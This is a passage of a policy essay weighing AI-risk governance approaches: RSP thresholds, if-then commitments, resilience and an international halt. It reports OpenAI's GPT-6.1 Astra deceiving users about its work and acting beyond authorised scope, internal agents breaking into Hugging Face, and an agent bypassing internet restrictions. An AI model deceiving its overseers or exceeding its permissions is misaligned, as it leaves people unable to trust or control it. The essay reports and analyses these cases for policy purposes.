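Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that above certain thresholds every developer should have to make a "strong argument" that its systems won't cause a catastrophe, ideally to an independent body that decides whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic's own promise to meet this standard, delaying if necessary, covers only limited circumstances, such as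 when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a good tripwire. The company added it in October 2024 and has changed it four times since. One way to cross it now is for AI progress to run at double the expected rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by nine, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. In July the company decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was only making up for a slowdown from other causes. It wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

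METR estimated that the speed-up at Anthropic was just under twofold, but the margin of error extended well above twofold, so even a careful outside measurement couldn't establish whether the speed-up had reached that level.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks readers to imagine what they would have promised in 2020, such as a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have now met that condition, so companies should keep the promise. People in 2020 might have written such a rule, but they would have known little about how the behaviour would look in practice, and some early tripwires were badly chosen. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter protections. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, didn't need them.

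When a company loosens a threshold as a model approaches it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company learned that the threshold was wrong or just wanted to avoid crossing it. Companies could make the difference easier to see by having an independent body approve any such change.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of alignment test.

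The model OpenAI shelved was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off developers face between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up whenever a task gets difficult.

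OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was worse than the previous model in ways that mattered. Ordinary test results were enough evidence for a decision of this size. The burden of proof was on the people who wanted to release the model, so nobody had to prove that it would cause a catastrophe. Withholding it by mistake would also have done fairly little harm, since the company could turn to improving its future models.

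The case is less encouraging about larger decisions. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. A model that was better at hiding its deception might have passed. The decision also covered only public release, while many of the known security incidents of 2026 involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. That summer, hundreds of its internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI set a better precedent for internal models a week before the Astra decision, when it said it had paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions to ask a public chatbot a question.

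Competitive pressure also seemed weaker than Anthropic had feared in February. In September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with him. But it is easy to agree with a call to slow down, and none of them had accepted a rule that someone else could enforce.

### Restriction and resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should be very reluctant to impose such a rule. In their 2026 essay they were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary action, including limits on what companies may release. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

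- it is precautionary, restricting activity because of harms that people expect but nobody has yet shown, especially when a milder alternative exists
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it needs to be. By this test, a law requiring incident reports is hardly extraordinary. A law halting training would have the first feature and, where the fear is misuse, the second. If a president decreed the halt, it would have all three.

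They also argue that restrictions on access to powerful AI won't last. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy and even military action, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The basic methods of building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep a capability out of the wrong hands would have to restrict more and more, perhaps including downloadable models and published research. A single discovery that made training cheaper could then make all these restrictions ineffective.

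They would rather build resilience. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved their software, repaired faults faster and paid people to report weaknesses, and nobody restricted access to computers. For years, programs have been far better than any unaided person at finding security flaws, and defenders used them too because they were freely available. Against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These defences are useful whether a terrorist gets help from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague, so they are worth having whichever forecast about AI is right.

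Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early years of the internet were painful, when teenagers brought down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They also accept that testing a model before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. A delay of a few months may greatly help a hospital that needs three months to repair its systems, even if it would achieve little as part of a policy of permanent restriction.

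The essay is about misuse, and its argument is much weaker for loss of control, because resilience depends on recovery and people can't recover from a bad outcome of that kind. Society learned to handle computer worms by suffering from them first. Many of the new defences would also rely on AI systems to find flaws and watch for attacks. If these systems had the same hidden fault as the ones they were guarding against, they might fail together.

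Resilience still has some value here. A system trying to take control would have to get past the same computer security as a human attacker, so with better security it would need to be more capable to succeed. This may leave more time to act, but it can't show that the next model is safe to build.

### Halting before proof

Yudkowsky and Soares would reverse the burden of proof. They think any evidence strong enough to convince everyone would come from a system already able to kill everyone, so waiting for proof of danger guarantees acting too late. They want an international treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence. Nobody knows how much computing power is safe, so they would set the limit low, and they suggest international monitoring of anyone with more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

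Their conclusion follows easily if their probability of disaster is right, because that probability is far above any figure in the first table. It could also follow from a much lower probability. If the loss from a bad outcome were 1,000 instead of 100, and everything else in the table stayed the same, a halt would be worthwhile at a probability of about 3 per cent. People who care about future generations have a reason to use the larger loss.

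Deciding when to end a halt would be difficult, because current tests can't rule out rare or hidden misbehaviour. If developers must prove safety and no method exists for proving it, a temporary halt becomes permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares might accept that, but anyone who thinks the danger is moderate would give up a great deal by accepting it. A treaty should therefore specify what evidence would end the halt, and fund research that might produce that evidence.

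Enforcement may be less hopeless than Kapoor and Narayanan's argument suggests. They are right that capabilities spread within months of first appearing, but the most powerful new models still come from very large data centres full of scarce chips, which inspectors could find. It should be easier to stop companies from building something new than to stop people from copying what already exists, though cheaper training would gradually make both harder.

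The table compares the approaches.

| Approach | Who has to produce evidence | If the evidence stays ambiguous | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before restriction | People who see a danger | Development continues | Low, because few alarms lead to action |
| Process rules | Companies, by testing and reporting | Companies keep reporting | Paperwork and some lost secrecy |
| If-then commitments | Whoever runs the tests, usually the company | Whoever judges the threshold decides | Extra protections or delay for a model |
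| Resilience | Nobody | Work on defences continues | Low, because the defences have other uses |
| Halt before proof | Companies that want to build | The halt continues | Lost benefits and new state powers, perhaps for decades |

Anthropic's recommended "strong argument" standard falls between an if-then commitment and a halt. The developer has to make the case only above a threshold, and the case has to be strong but not certain. The risk ceilings and adaptive speed limits discussed earlier could work in the same way, and all of these need a judge the companies don't control.

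### How long agreement and enforcement take

Scientists could help governments agree by jointly stating what they know. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) found that researchers had many ways to produce evidence about AI and a few ways to summarise it, but no established way to reach a consensus on what it meant for policy. Bommasani wanted NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to lead the work of building one. He wrote the proposal before the United Nations set up its scientific panel.

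His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its experts discuss their disagreements until they can settle them or describe them in standard terms for likelihood, and they record dissent. The process has earned a lot of trust, but it is slow. The panel has produced six main reports in the 37 years since it was founded in 1988, about one every six years. If governments waited for that kind of agreement about AI, the findings would describe systems several generations old.

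If-then commitments were meant to avoid this delay by settling the response beforehand, but this works only if people agree that the condition has been met. By the time Anthropic's laboratory trial ended, newer models had replaced the ones it was about, so the argument shifted from what to do to whether Anthropic's thresholds for doing it had been met.

Starting trials while models are still far enough below the dangerous level of ability would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful trial takes 9 months and the protections take another 3 to build, while the relevant ability doubles every 4 months. The ability will double three times before the protections are ready, so the trial has to begin when a model is at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up and the ability doubles every 2 months, it will double six times, and the trial has to begin at one sixty-fourth.

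At that level, a model may look harmless to almost everyone, and many alarms will be false. A government could hardly justify a halt each time, but it could justify starting the trial, preparing the protections and requiring the company to report its progress, because it can stop all of these if the results are reassuring. With faster testing, it could wait for a more capable model before taking even these steps. In the second case, cutting the trial from 9 months to 3 would return the starting point to one-eighth of the dangerous level.
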